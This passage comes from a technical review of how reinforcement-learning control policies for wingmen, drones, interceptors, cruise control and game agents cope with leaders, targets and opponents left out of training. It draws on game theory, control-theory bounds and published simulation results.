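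These results mostly concern networks trained on examples with correct answers, and often assume infinite width. In reinforcement learning, the policy's own actions determine its training data, and the wingman's network had 64 hidden nodes. The theorems are therefore more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for predicting what a given policy will do. They can also understate how well a network will perform. *Into the danger zone* (2026) describes growing evidence from scientific applications that trained networks often work well much further from their data than pessimistic guarantees imply.

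### Why opponents allow a guarantee and partners do not

Game theory needs no assumption that a new opponent resembles the old ones. It assumes instead that the game has two players and is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. In the following invented game, a pursuer guards one side while an evader breaks to one side. The numbers are the pursuer's chances of a capture, in per cent:

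| | Evader breaks left | Evader breaks right |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuer guards left | 80 | 20 |
| Pursuer guards right | 40 | 60 |

If the pursuer guards left at random a quarter of the time and right otherwise, it captures a left-breaking evader with probability ¼ × 80 + ¾ × 40 = 50 per cent and a right-breaking evader with probability ¼ × 20 + ¾ × 60 = 50 per cent. No evader can reduce the chance of capture below 50 per cent, however strange its behaviour, and an evader that breaks each way half the time can limit any pursuer to 50 per cent. This figure is the value of the game, and the strategy that guarantees it is a minimax strategy.

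A policy's exploitability is the value of the game minus the policy's result against its worst-case opponent. The minimax strategy has an exploitability of 0. If the value is 50 per cent and a pursuer that always guards left can drop to 20 per cent, its exploitability is 30 points.

Always guarding left can nevertheless be the better strategy in training. If the evader breaks left 90 per cent of the time, always guarding left captures it 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the minimax strategy. Training against that evader alone therefore rewards the policy for becoming exploitable. *StratFormer* (2026) describes the same trade-off in poker, where the best response to one opponent can lose heavily if the assumptions about that opponent are wrong.

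Published exploitability figures follow different conventions. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) measures the exploitability of one player's strategy, as we do here. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages over both players. For example, if a pursuer who always guards left is exploitable by 30 points and an evader who always breaks right is exploitable by 10, the average is 20.

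The minimax guarantee extends to zero-sum games with many steps, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as Markov games. It covers any behaviour within the rules, but not an aircraft faster than the model assumes or an action the model left out. It also requires that the opponent not learn the random choice in time to react to it, unless the model allows for that. The guaranteed value may be low; for example, a slow pursuer might be able to secure only a 5 per cent chance of capture.

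Someone also has to find the minimax strategy, which is feasible for the small poker game in *StratFormer*, with six cards and 936 distinguishable decision situations. A million iterations brought the exploitability below one millionth. Simulated air combat is far too large for an exact calculation. Training an adversary against the policy gives only a lower bound on its exploitability, because a better adversary may exist.

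In a two-player zero-sum game, any minimax strategy secures at least the value of the game against any opponent. When the players are partners, however, a strategy that is optimal with one partner can fail with another. Suppose two pilots who meet head-on each score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. "Always left" and "always right" are both perfect conventions, but a pilot who follows one scores 0 with a pilot who follows the other.

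The pilot can still guarantee an average score of 0.5 with any partner by treating the partner as an adversary and choosing a side at random. No policy can guarantee more in a single encounter, and with ten equally good conventions the limit would be 0.1. However, choosing at random gives up half the score with a partner who would have cooperated perfectly.

If the pilots meet repeatedly, a policy with memory can switch after a failure and will then do well if its partner has a fixed habit. But if both pilots switch after every failure, they will keep failing to coordinate.

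*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) derives a guarantee for a limited set of partners. During training, the method searches for the mixture of training partners that is worst for the current policy and trains the policy on that mixture. Ideally, the resulting policy has a known minimum average score for every mixture of those partners. A lower minimum also holds for partners who behave much like one in the set. The permitted reduction grows with the square of the episode's length, as in the return bounds.

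If one training partner always sabotages the task, every policy scores 0 with it, so the worst-case score cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones. Villin and colleagues therefore also consider regret, the difference between the policy's score and the best score possible with the same partner. *ROTATE* (2025) minimises the worst regret, but only over competent teammates. This restriction is sensible for colleagues but harder to justify on a road, where some drivers are incompetent.

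### A guarantee against any manoeuvre of limited strength

Control theory takes a different approach to a lead aircraft. It treats the lead's acceleration as a disturbance whose strength has a known limit but which may otherwise vary in any way. Let x be the distance from the follower to its assigned position, measured along a fixed direction. Suppose the follower accelerates by 0.1 m/s² for every metre of this error, and by a further 0.6 m/s² for every metre per second at which the error is growing. If the assigned position moves with the lead's acceleration a, the error obeys

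x″ + 0.6x′ + 0.1x = a

In the 1.6 g turn used as an example for the wingman (300 metres per second, 3 degrees per second), a is 15.7 m/s². If that acceleration kept a fixed direction, the error would settle at 15.7/0.1 = 157 metres. In a turn it rotates with the aircraft at ω = 0.0524 radians per second, and the error settles at

15.7 / √((0.1 − ω²)² + (0.6ω)²) ≈ 154 metres

The calculation uses no training data. An engineer who had never considered a turn would get the same result from the same controller.

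The equation also limits the error for manoeuvres not specified in advance. The lead's acceleration t seconds ago affects the present error in proportion to 10 · e^(−0.3t) · sin(0.1t), which dies away quickly. The sizes of these effects over all past times add up to 10.0. If the follower starts at the correct position and velocity, its error in metres can therefore never exceed ten times the lead's maximum acceleration in m/s². For a maximum of 15.7 m/s², the limit is 157 metres, whether the lead zigzags, corners suddenly or mixes the two. An initial position error falls below 1 per cent of its starting value within 20 seconds.

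A limit of 157 metres would satisfy the 250-metre criterion used for the wingman, but not a stricter one of 50 metres. Stronger corrections would reduce the limit, but would require harder manoeuvring and make the follower more sensitive to noisy measurements. A follower that could measure and copy the lead's acceleration would do better still.

The guarantee also requires that the follower can carry out the commands. In the worst case, this controller commands 1.29 times the lead's maximum acceleration, or about 2.1 g. That acceleration might be in any direction, including straight ahead, where few aircraft could achieve it.

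The guarantee does not extend to a neural policy, even one that behaves exactly like this controller throughout training, because the proof relies on corrections that keep growing with the error. If training never required more than 12 m/s² and the network's output levels off there, a lead that accelerates at 15.7 m/s² in a constant direction would pull away at 3.7 m/s². It would be a further 185 metres ahead after ten seconds, and the error would keep growing without limit.

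Verification could restore the guarantee. If a proof shows that the network's command stays within 1 m/s² of the controller's for every error and closing speed that can arise, the difference acts as a slightly stronger disturbance and the limit rises from 157 metres to 167. Testing many points would not be enough, because the difference could still exceed 1 m/s² between them. Kirk and colleagues expect verification to require substantial resources and note that it may have to be repeated after every update, which favours policies that remain frozen.

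Some failures are unavoidable under any policy. If the follower takes two seconds to respond to a 1.6 g turn, the lead has already moved 31 metres off its previous line. Or suppose two cars are travelling on a road at 30 metres per second, 20 metres apart, when the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². The car behind responds after half a second and can brake at only 6 m/s². It needs 90 metres to stop, including the 15 metres it covers before braking, while the car in front needs 56. The car behind will hit the car in front unless it can steer around it, regardless of how its policy was trained.

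## Simulation tests with new motion by a leader or target

A simulation can test a policy on manoeuvres for which no theorem gives a useful bound, but the result applies only to the motions the tester chose. In the simplest version, the leader or target moves in a way that was not included in training and does not react to the policy. Most studies of this kind compare a learned policy with a conventional controller, and which one performs better often depends on the measure used.

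### Drones trained on static targets

In *Learning to Fly*, Jamwal and Chebrolu trained simulated drones to keep a target in the centre of the camera image and at a set distance. The target never moved during a training episode, but its position varied between episodes by up to 1.5 metres sideways and 1 metre vertically. In the hardest test, the target flew a helix with a four-second cycle, swinging up to 0.6 metres sideways, 0.45 metres towards or away from the drone and 0.35 metres up or down. The continuous motion was new, but most single views of the target were probably familiar because these swings were small compared with the range of positions in training.

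One learned policy trained on the full range of target positions from the start. The other followed a curriculum that started with nearby, central targets and gradually widened the range. For comparison, Jamwal and Chebrolu wrote two conventional controllers, one that only centred the target and one that also regulated the distance. They tuned both on static targets and did not change the settings afterwards. None of the four was trained or tuned on moving targets.

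| Controller | Reward, static target | Reward, helix | Change | Success on helix | Survival on helix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, full range from the outset | 89.4 | 82.6 | −7.6% | 0.41 | 97.3% |
| Learned, with curriculum | 87.4 | 84.0 | −3.9% | 0.42 | 97.7% |
| Conventional, centring only | 99.4 | 87.7 | −11.7% | 0.52 | 94.6% |
| Conventional, centring and distance | 102.1 | 86.0 | −15.8% | 0.68 | 84.9% |

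Success is the share of time steps in which the target was in view and the errors in centring and distance were both below fixed thresholds. Survival is the share of flights that reached the time limit without a flight failure.

The learned policies lost less reward when the target began to move, so they have the smaller generalisation gap. They also failed in flight less often. But both conventional controllers still earned more reward on the helix and kept the target in position more of the time. An operator who must avoid losing the drone would choose a learned policy, while one who needs the target in position would choose the controller that regulates distance. That controller's success rate would be at least 0.53 even if every flight that ended early counted as a complete failure, so early endings do not explain its higher rate.

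The conventional controllers probably react more strongly to small errors, which would help them track accurately but also make them easier to disturb. Random noise in the target's measured position reduced the conventional controllers' reward by 37 and 39 per cent and the learned policies' reward by 25 and 27 per cent, which fits this explanation.

When the target swung only from side to side, at the same frequency and over the same distance as in the helix, no controller's reward changed by more than 2.5 per cent. Larger losses appeared when the target also moved vertically and in depth.

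The curriculum's advantage is less certain than it appears from the percentages. More than half of the difference between the two learned policies' losses arises because the curriculum policy started with a lower score on static targets. On the helix it was ahead by 1.4 points, less than the typical variation between runs.

In *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026), a learned policy for steering a car had an average error of 0.31 metres on the S-shaped course used in training, and of 0.20 and 0.19 metres on two new courses. The error fell because the new courses had gentler curves and were easier to follow. The policy was the most accurate of four controllers on the training course, but on each new course two conventional controllers beat it, with errors between 0.11 and 0.14 metres. It stayed within the permitted corridor throughout, so it transferred safely.

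### Withheld manoeuvres in an intercept simulation

Gaudet's *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* tested simulated interceptors against whole types of manoeuvre withheld from training. In training, the target made step changes in acceleration, wove from side to side at a steady rhythm, or jinked (switched direction at irregular times). The test added a weave with a varying rhythm and the abruptly switching vertical S. The target did not react to the interceptor.

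The test also used new starting conditions, including steeper approaches and a wider range of target speeds. To separate the effect of the new manoeuvres from that of the new starts, Gaudet also tested the familiar manoeuvres from the new starting conditions. An intercept counted as successful if the interceptor passed within 25 centimetres of the target. With 5,000 simulated engagements per case, each percentage has a margin of error of at most about 1.4 points.

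| Target's manoeuvre | Conventional control | Conventional, with learned adjustment | Learned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar types, mixed | 73% | 83% | 92% |
| Weave with varying rhythm (withheld) | 58% | 54% | 92% |
| Vertical S (withheld) | 42% | 47% | 70% |

The learned controller had the highest success rate in every row, and its rate did not fall on the varying weave. Learned adjustments improved the conventional system's performance on familiar manoeuvres but made it slightly worse on the varying weave.

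It is harder to tell how much of each decline came from unfamiliarity, because the row for familiar manoeuvres combines easy and difficult ones. In separate tests from the original starting conditions, the conventional system succeeded against 98 per cent of step manoeuvres, 66 per cent of jinks and 47 per cent of steady weaves. Its 58 per cent success rate against the varying weave is therefore not evidence that the new rhythm reduced its performance.

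The steady weave is also the natural comparison for the vertical S, because the two differ only in how abruptly the acceleration switches. From the weave to the vertical S, the conventional system falls from 47 to 42 per cent and the learned one from 95 to 70. The learned controller is still far better on the vertical S, but its generalisation gap is larger. The comparison is approximate because the starting conditions differ, although they had little effect on the mixed results, which were 70, 80 and 95 per cent from the original starts and 73, 83 and 92 from the new ones.

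### Cars following cars

Car-following is closer to the wingman's task, and researchers have long trained policies for it behind leaders that never change speed. In *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) trained a cruise controller this way and compared it with model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the car to plan the next few seconds, carries out the first step and then plans again. The objective to be minimised gave equal weight to the error in the gap, the commanded acceleration and the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

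In training, each episode started with a gap within 5 metres of the desired one. Over 75 test starts in that range, the policy's cost was on average 5.8 per cent above the optimum. In another 75 starts, Lin and colleagues simulated a car cutting in and leaving the gap 10 to 20 metres too short. The policy's excess cost rose to 17.2 per cent, and it increased as the starting gap moved further outside the trained range. MPC stayed within about 0.1 per cent of the optimum in both sets, but it had an exact model of the simulated car, which no controller has on a real road.

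The researchers then tested both controllers in a detailed simulation of a Toyota Prius following a leader that drove standard speed profiles. The policy had never trained behind a leader that changed speed, and MPC's model also assumed a constant speed. This time MPC had the higher cost, by 7.5 per cent in city driving, 22.2 per cent in aggressive driving and 52.2 per cent on the motorway. The policy's cost was lower because it changed its acceleration more smoothly, but MPC kept the gap more accurately. In city driving, MPC's gap was at most 1.4 metres too long, compared with up to 7.4 metres for the policy.

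The new car makes this a poor test of generalisation to new motion. It responded to commands 0.2 seconds late and had limited power. Neither was present in the policy's training or in MPC's model. In this car, MPC did much worse than the policy even when the leader drove at a constant 30 metres per second. The changes to the car may therefore explain much of the difference on the motorway.

In *Implications of stop-and-go traffic on training learning-based car-following control*, Zhou, Wang and Cook examined whether a policy needs varied leaders in training. In their analysis and simulations, reinforcement learning behind constant-speed leaders produced policies that also worked in other traffic, while training in stop-and-go traffic made it harder to reach the best policy. Behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy recorded driving, did need stop-and-go traffic in its data.

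A plausible reason is that a recording of steady driving contains very few corrections, so many rules fit it equally well. A policy that learns by trial and error makes its own mistakes and has to practise correcting them, even if the leader never changes speed.

A harder test produced much worse results. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 12 frozen cruise controllers behind a leader that either braked from about 15 to 7 metres per second or came to a stop and moved off again. Eight controllers came from reinforcement learning on stored data, three came from behaviour cloning and one was a hand-written rule. They also varied the car's weight, the slope of the road and the response to commands. Of 2,400 runs, 904 ended in a collision, and only 1,001 kept the required distance throughout (3 metres plus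 the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds).

Changes to the car cannot explain all the failures, because only 8 per cent of the stop-and-go runs with the standard car on a level road kept the required distance. The hand-written rule also struggled, keeping the required distance in 93 of its 200 runs (47 per cent), compared with 41 per cent for the learned controllers. The collisions were all avoidable, since the same 2,400 runs produced none when the group added a safety filter that corrected the controller's command if it predicted too short a gap. Depending on the filter, between 1,437 and 2,375 runs kept the required distance, though the filters had exact measurements from the simulator.

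These policies learned from stored data and could not try out their own corrections, which may partly explain why they did worse than those of Zhou, Wang and Cook. The stored data may also have included similar braking, so the results show how the controllers handled demanding leaders but do not measure a generalisation gap.

*Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) placed a car controlled by a learned policy between two others and simulated 400 combinations of braking by the cars in front and behind, 100 times each. The car avoided a collision in 99 per cent of runs, compared with 37 per cent for standard driver assistance. This is strong evidence that the policy can handle the tested combinations, but it is evidence of generalisation only if training left out some of those braking rates. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control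 strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025), a car controlled by a learned policy followed recorded leaders towards traffic lights. In the sample runs, after the leader's motion changed, the car returned to a safe distance and matched the leader's speed again.

### The effect of broader training

*Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) took a driving policy trained only at intersections and tested it on motorway merging, where it never succeeded. In the densest traffic, model predictive control (MPC) merged successfully in 87.8 per cent of runs, and a hybrid of MPC and reinforcement learning did so in 83.3 per cent.

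Drone racing provides the clearest measurements of what broader training can do. The gates don't move, but a new track requires an unfamiliar sequence of turns, much as a new leader would. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, tested policies on 40 unseen tracks, with 25 attempts at each. An attempt succeeded if the drone completed at least one lap and did not crash. Policies trained on a single track succeeded in 0.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 2.4 per cent for an earlier method that gradually altered the training tracks and 69.8 per cent for the group's broadly trained policy. A version that steered using a camera and some measurements of its own motion succeeded in 60.8 per cent.

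The single-track policies seem to have memorised a flight path. The group took a policy trained on a figure-eight track and added a gate on its usual path. The drone could have completed the track by flying exactly as before, but the extra gate changed its observations, and it crashed after passing through the gate. Another policy turned the wrong way at the first gate of a new track, in the direction its training track had required.

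To train the broad policy, Green and colleagues wrote a program that generates tracks:

1. It picks random points in the flying space, keeping them a minimum distance apart and away from the edges.
2. It fits a smooth closed curve to the points.
3. It places gates at equal distances along the curve, each facing in the direction of flight.
4. If two gates are too close together or a gate is too near the edge, it discards the track and starts again.

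The curve guarantees at least one smooth path through all the gates. Gates placed at random often have no such path, or form a track from which the policy learns little.

The policy trained on 96 tracks in parallel, and a second program replaced those from which it had stopped learning. For each track, this program calculated the rank correlation ρ between time and reward over the latest 600 results. A ρ near 1 means that reward is still rising steadily, and a ρ near 0 that it has levelled off. In each round of training, the program replaced the track with probability

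1 / (1 + 1000ρ²)

This is 100 per cent when ρ is 0, 9 per cent when ρ is 0.1 and about 1 per cent when ρ is 0.3. The program made about 3,000 replacements in total during training.

The group scored each attempt as zero if it failed and as one divided by the fastest lap time in seconds if it succeeded. The averages over the test tracks separate the contributions of the different parts:

| Training | Average score |
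|---|---|
| One track | 0.0003 |
| 96 tracks, never replaced | 0.100 |
| 96 tracks, replaced at random | 0.097 |
| 96 tracks, replaced when learning levels off | 0.111 |
| The same, with a small penalty on large network weights | 0.165 |
| The same, with gates placed at random instead of along a curve | 0.081 |

Training on many tracks at once accounts for most of the improvement, and the choice of tracks also matters. The replacement rule, the most elaborate part of the method, adds only about 10 per cent.

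The broad policy was slower than policies dedicated to a single track. Green and colleagues report that the dedicated policies' lap times were 14.5 per cent shorter, averaged over four tracks. Relative to the dedicated policies' times, the broad policy's laps took 18 per cent longer on average, with a range of 9 to 37 per cent.

The 69.8 per cent also needs qualification, because 31 of the 40 test tracks, though new to the policy, came from the generator used in training. The group says it has not yet characterised performance on other families of tracks or with moving gates.

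Broader training also works when it varies the simulated physics or the starting positions, which is known as domain randomisation. According to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a wider range covers more differences from reality but makes learning harder and can make the policy overcautious. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking robot followed a commanded forward speed most accurately after training with intermediate ranges. Its average error was 0.20 metres per second, compared with 0.35 after training with narrow ranges and 0.27 with wide ones.

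Different kinds of variation in training also improve different aspects of performance. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) removed one source of variation at a time from the training of a simulated drifting car and tested it on figures of eight. Without varied starting states, the success rate fell from 75 to 46 per cent. Without varied paths, it hardly changed (73 per cent), but the average path-following error rose by 52 per cent. If the same holds for a wingman, varied starting states would help it avoid losing the leader, and varied leader motion would help it hold its position precisely.

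The kind of situations added to training can matter more than their number. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a policy on overtaking in simulated races and tested it with small-scale vehicles on collision courses. When the other vehicle approached head-on, the policy avoided 30 per cent of collisions. A version also trained with the direction of travel reversed avoided 60 per cent. Model predictive control (MPC), slowed by its calculations, avoided 10 per cent.

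The order of training matters if a policy loses the ability to handle old situations as it learns new ones. When Green and colleagues trained one policy on four tracks in succession, its success on each track fell to zero once training moved to the next. The curriculum in *Learning to Fly* avoids this because its widening range still includes the earlier target positions. Even so, curricula did not consistently help on static targets. With the same amount of training, direct training centred the target most accurately, while the curriculum that widened the range of positions had the highest success rate.

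### When memory helps

Memory was essential in the intercept study. When Gaudet replaced the learned controller's memory layer with an ordinary one, its success rate fell from 100 to 6 per cent, even though the target made no evasive manoeuvres and conditions were ideal. In the racing study, memory was slightly harmful. When Green and colleagues added it to their policy, the score fell by 13.4 per cent, mainly because the policy completed fewer tracks. Training also took eight hours instead of two.

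Both results make sense given what the policies could observe. The racing policy received the drone's velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, its last command and the positions of the next two gates. That is nearly everything it needs to choose a good action, so earlier observations add little, and the larger network is harder to train.

According to Gaudet, the interceptor needs memory because memory can act as an integrator, which adds up past errors. An integrator keeps increasing the correction as long as any error remains, which prevents a constant error like the one a wingman might settle into during a steady turn. The required correction varied with speed and altitude, and the present error alone was not enough to determine it.

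Memory might help a wingman behind a turning leader in the same way, but neither study tested this. Gaudet reports the result without memory only for a target that did not manoeuvre, and the racing gates never moved. Green and colleagues also tested memory only with full measurements, not in the camera version, where gates can drop out of view. A direct test would take two policies that follow a straight-flying leader equally well, one with memory and one without, and compare them when the leader turns.

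### What scripted motion leaves out

A script tests one version of a manoeuvre, and a small change to it can alter the result completely. In the intercept study, Gaudet also varied the rhythm of the steady weave:

| Time for one full weave | Conventional control | Learned control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 seconds | 50% | 63% |
| 1 second | 24% | 88% |

The training range was 0.5 to 3 seconds. The learned controller therefore succeeded every time at a rhythm well outside that range, and did worst at one on its edge, where its 63 per cent success rate was even lower than its 70 per cent on the withheld vertical S. A manoeuvre can be unfamiliar without being difficult, and a test with a single withheld motion cannot separate the two effects. The helix in the drone study had only one rhythm, so a faster or slower one might have changed the ranking of the four controllers.

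The motions that testers hold out also tend to resemble the training motions. The vertical S, for example, is a weave with abrupt switches, and most of the unseen racing tracks came from the generator used in training. Good results on such tests are evidence that a policy can handle similar motions, but not that it can handle a leader that does something different in kind, such as breaking off to land.

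A scripted target also does not take advantage of what it sees. In the table, the conventional system does worst against a one-second weave and the learned system does worst against a half-second weave. Averaged over the three rhythms, the conventional system succeeds 58 per cent of the time and the learned system 84 per cent. A target that could work out the best rhythm to use against each system would reduce these rates to 24 and 63 per cent, even if it knew only these three rhythms.

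## Simulation tests against opponents left out of training

Researchers measure how well a policy copes with unfamiliar opponents that react to it by training it against one set of opponents, freezing it, and testing it against both that set and a held-out set. The two scores are comparable only if both tests use new encounters with the same range of starting positions. Researchers must also not use the held-out opponents to choose training settings or decide which training run to keep, because those choices would adapt the policy to them.

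A policy may perform differently against held-out opponents only because they are stronger or weaker than the familiar ones. An early experiment avoided this problem by using every agent as both a familiar and an unfamiliar opponent.

### Agents that know only each other

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents to play laser tag on small grid maps. An agent scored a point by hitting its opponent twice with a beam of light, which sent the opponent back to a starting point. The two agents learned at the same time, and each treated the other as part of its environment. The group repeated the training with different random seeds, then paired agents from separate runs, a test known as cross-play.

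These invented results from three runs show how the group's measure, joint-policy correlation, works. Each number is the combined score of the two agents:

| | Player 2 from run A | Player 2 from run B | Player 2 from run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run A | 30 | 18 | 21 |
| Player 1 from run B | 20 | 29 | 19 |
| Player 1 from run C | 22 | 20 | 31 |

Agents that trained together are on the diagonal, and their average score is D = 30. The average for strangers is O = 20. The proportional loss is

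(D − O) / D = (30 − 20) / 30 = 33 per cent

Every agent counts towards both averages, so differences in skill between the runs largely cancel out.

The average score on the smallest map was 30.4 for agents that had trained together and 20.0 for agents that had not, a loss of 34 per cent. On the largest map, where the agents could see less of their surroundings, the score fell from 20.2 to 5.7, a loss of 72 per cent. All the agents were trained with the same algorithm and settings, and only the random seed differed between training runs. When the agents collected apples instead of tagging each other, the loss was 0.3 per cent, presumably because neither agent's success depended much on the other.

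The measure adds both agents' scores, and being tagged cost no points, so the loss means that agents that had not trained together made fewer tags between them than agents that had. It does not show which agent played worse. In a zero-sum game the combined score would always be zero, so a tester would have to record each side's result separately. The 2017 training methods are now dated, but the same cross-play test works for newer ones.

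### Self-play, opponent pools and population training

Self-play gives a policy a steady supply of opponents without anyone having to write them. In its simplest form it repeats three steps:

1. The policy plays against a copy of itself.
2. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to do better against that copy.
3. The adjusted policy replaces the copy as the opponent.

The opponent improves along with the policy, so it is rarely far too weak or too strong. But a policy that beats its latest copy has not necessarily become better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays rock would learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, beating its predecessor each time but ending up where it started. *COvolve* (2026) describes similar forgetting in a system where language models write both the policies and the environments that challenge them. It reports that the latest policy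 lost the ability to handle earlier environments, whereas a weighted mixture of all the saved policies preserved worst-case performance.

An opponent pool reduces this forgetting by keeping old copies and drawing a training opponent from them at random. The pool may still fill up with near-copies. Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the pool contains one rock and one paper. Paper averages 0.5 against this pool and scissors averages 0, so training produces another paper. Paper and scissors are tied when the pool has two papers, and scissors becomes the better choice only when it has three.

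Training against many near-copies of one opponent can also leave a policy weak against a rare one. In the pursuit game described earlier, a pool of 49 evaders that break left and one that breaks right would train the pursuer to always guard left, which an evader could exploit by breaking right.

Population training chooses opponents more deliberately. The method of Lanctot and colleagues, policy-space response oracles, works as follows:

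1. Play all the saved policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to calculate how often each saved policy should appear as an opponent, for example by finding the minimax mixture.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from this mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the collection and start again.

If the collection contains rock and paper, the minimax mixture is paper alone, and the next policy is scissors. The method therefore finds all three strategies without producing duplicates. However, the scissors policy did not train against rock in that round. To limit such gaps, the group gave every saved policy a minimum chance of appearing as an opponent.

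A faster version of this method used ten levels of policies, which trained against mixtures that included the lower levels. In laser tag, it reduced the loss in score with unfamiliar opponents from 34 to 5.5 per cent on the smallest map and from 72 to 15 per cent on the largest. The combined score with familiar opponents fell by about 7 per cent on both maps, but the score with unfamiliar ones rose from 20.0 to 26.6 on the smallest map and from 5.7 to 15.9 on the largest. Five levels did almost as well as ten on the largest map, with a loss of 15.6 per cent.

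The more recent *Beyond Static Evaluation* tested capture-the-flag strategies written by language models. The method mentioned earlier, whose win rate was almost 44 points lower against held-out opponents, used a fixed opponent pool. Another method added its own best strategies to the pool, and its win rate fell only from 74.3 to 61.7 per cent. The two methods also differed in other ways, such as how many games they used to confirm that a strategy was good. When the researchers removed only the growing pool, a score combining wins and margins fell from 0.521 to 0.450, but this was a single run and the difference could be due to chance.

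### Simulated air combat

Han, Cheng and Lv (2024), in *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight*, trained a policy for a simulated F-16 against one hand-written opponent. The opponent always tried to track the policy's aircraft, and in training it also used three optional rules for avoiding flying too low or too slowly, escaping when that aircraft got behind it, and adjusting its closing speed. For the test, the researchers switched these rules on and off in every combination and ran 400 fights from random starting positions against each version.

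| Protection from flying low or slowly | Escape | Closing speed | Policy wins | Policy loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On (training opponent) | 85.75% | 9.25% |
| On | On | Off | 85.50% | 9.50% |
| On | Off | Off | 70.75% | 15.25% |
| On | Off | On | 70.00% | 15.25% |
| Off | On | Off | 56.50% | 30.50% |
| Off | On | On | 55.75% | 31.25% |
| Off | Off | Off | 54.00% | 30.50% |
| Off | Off | On | 53.00% | 31.50% |

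Han and colleagues label all eight opponents as unseen, but the version with all three rules is the training opponent. Against the other seven, the win rate ranged from 53.0 to 85.5 per cent and averaged 63.6, which gives a generalisation gap of about 22 percentage points.

All seven opponents have fewer rules than the training opponent, but this did not always make them easier to beat. Switching off the protection rule alone reduced the policy's win rate by 30 points, because part of its skill came from exploiting that rule.

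The seven unfamiliar opponents amount to about three distinct ones. The closing-speed rule made no measurable difference, because the aircraft were almost always too close together for it to apply. The four versions without protection produced win rates within 3.5 percentage points of each other, and each result, based on 400 fights, has a margin of error of up to 5 points.

These figures come from the best of ten training runs, so they may overstate how well the method performs. The researchers also don't report how any other controller performed against the same opponents.

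In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a pool of opponents in simulated fights between two teams of two aircraft. They started the pool with a hand-written policy and added versions of the policy being trained, up to a maximum of 50 opponents. They ranked opponents by win rate against the hand-written policy, which measures how strong the opponents are but not whether they behave differently. A policy trained only against opponents of fixed difficulty also reached a high win rate, which they attribute to overfitting.

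That explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require testing both versions against the same held-out opponents. To assess generalisation, the group instead ran 1,000 simulated fights against policies from other algorithms, which had trained against the same opponents in the same simulator. Their policy came out ahead, so it was probably the strongest of these policies, but the result is much weaker evidence of how it would cope with an opponent from outside that training setup.

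### New enemies in a video game

Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, tested a policy against types of enemy left out of its training. The policy controlled the heroine of *Horizon Forbidden West*, a game in which the player fights animal-like machines. It trained against 19 of the game's 43 machine types, one at a time, and none of the 19 could fly.

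| Enemy | Relation to training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thunderjaw | familiar | 75% |
| Specter Prime | familiar | 93% |
| Tremortusk | new type | 88% |
| Stormbird | new type | 89% |
| Dreadwing | new type, flies | 95% |
| Two Thunderjaws | familiar type, new number | 23% |
| Two Specter Primes | familiar type, new number | 33% |

The policy did well against all three new types, including the flying Dreadwing. The Thunderjaw and the Specter Prime are among the hardest enemies from training, so the table may make the new types look easier than familiar ones. A better comparison is the average win rate against all 19 familiar enemies, which ranged from 83 to 99 per cent across five styles of play that the group reports separately. The gap between new and familiar types therefore seems small.

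The choice of inputs probably helped. The policy received each enemy's position relative to the player, its health and a description of its body parts, so a new machine was partly a new combination of familiar features. The enemies were also game characters with a fixed set of attacks and did not learn from the policy's mistakes.

The policy did much worse against two familiar enemies at once than against one new enemy. If it had fought two Thunderjaws separately, it would have won both fights 56 per cent of the time (0.75²), and for two Specter Primes, 86 per cent. When it fought two together, it won only 23 per cent of the time against Thunderjaws and 33 per cent against Specter Primes. Fighting two enemies together is harder than fighting them separately, so some of this drop would remain even if the policy had practised it.

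### Opponent modelling

Opponent modelling explicitly trains a policy with memory to work out what kind of opponent it is facing. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared four methods of this kind with a policy that had neither memory nor an opponent model. Their own method works as follows:

1. Four recurrent networks read the policy's observations and past actions, and each condenses them into a short list of numbers.
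2. During training, each network learns to predict something different from its list: the opponent's next action, what the opponent observes, a later state of the game, or the policy's own future reward.
3. Another network learns how much weight to give each list and passes the weighted combination to the policy as an extra input.
4. In testing, the system no longer makes the predictions, and the policy needs only its own observations and actions.

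The group tested the methods against familiar and held-out opponents in a simplified poker game, a predator-prey game and a food-collecting game. In the predator-prey and food-collecting games, every method did worse against the held-out opponents. The new method usually matched or beat the others, so modelling the opponent improved performance against held-out opponents but did not close the gap.

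Performance also depends on what the method predicts. A method that predicted only future states was slightly better than the new method at collecting food when the held-out opponents were least varied. In the predator-prey game, however, it did worse than the policy without an opponent model, even against opponents seen in training.

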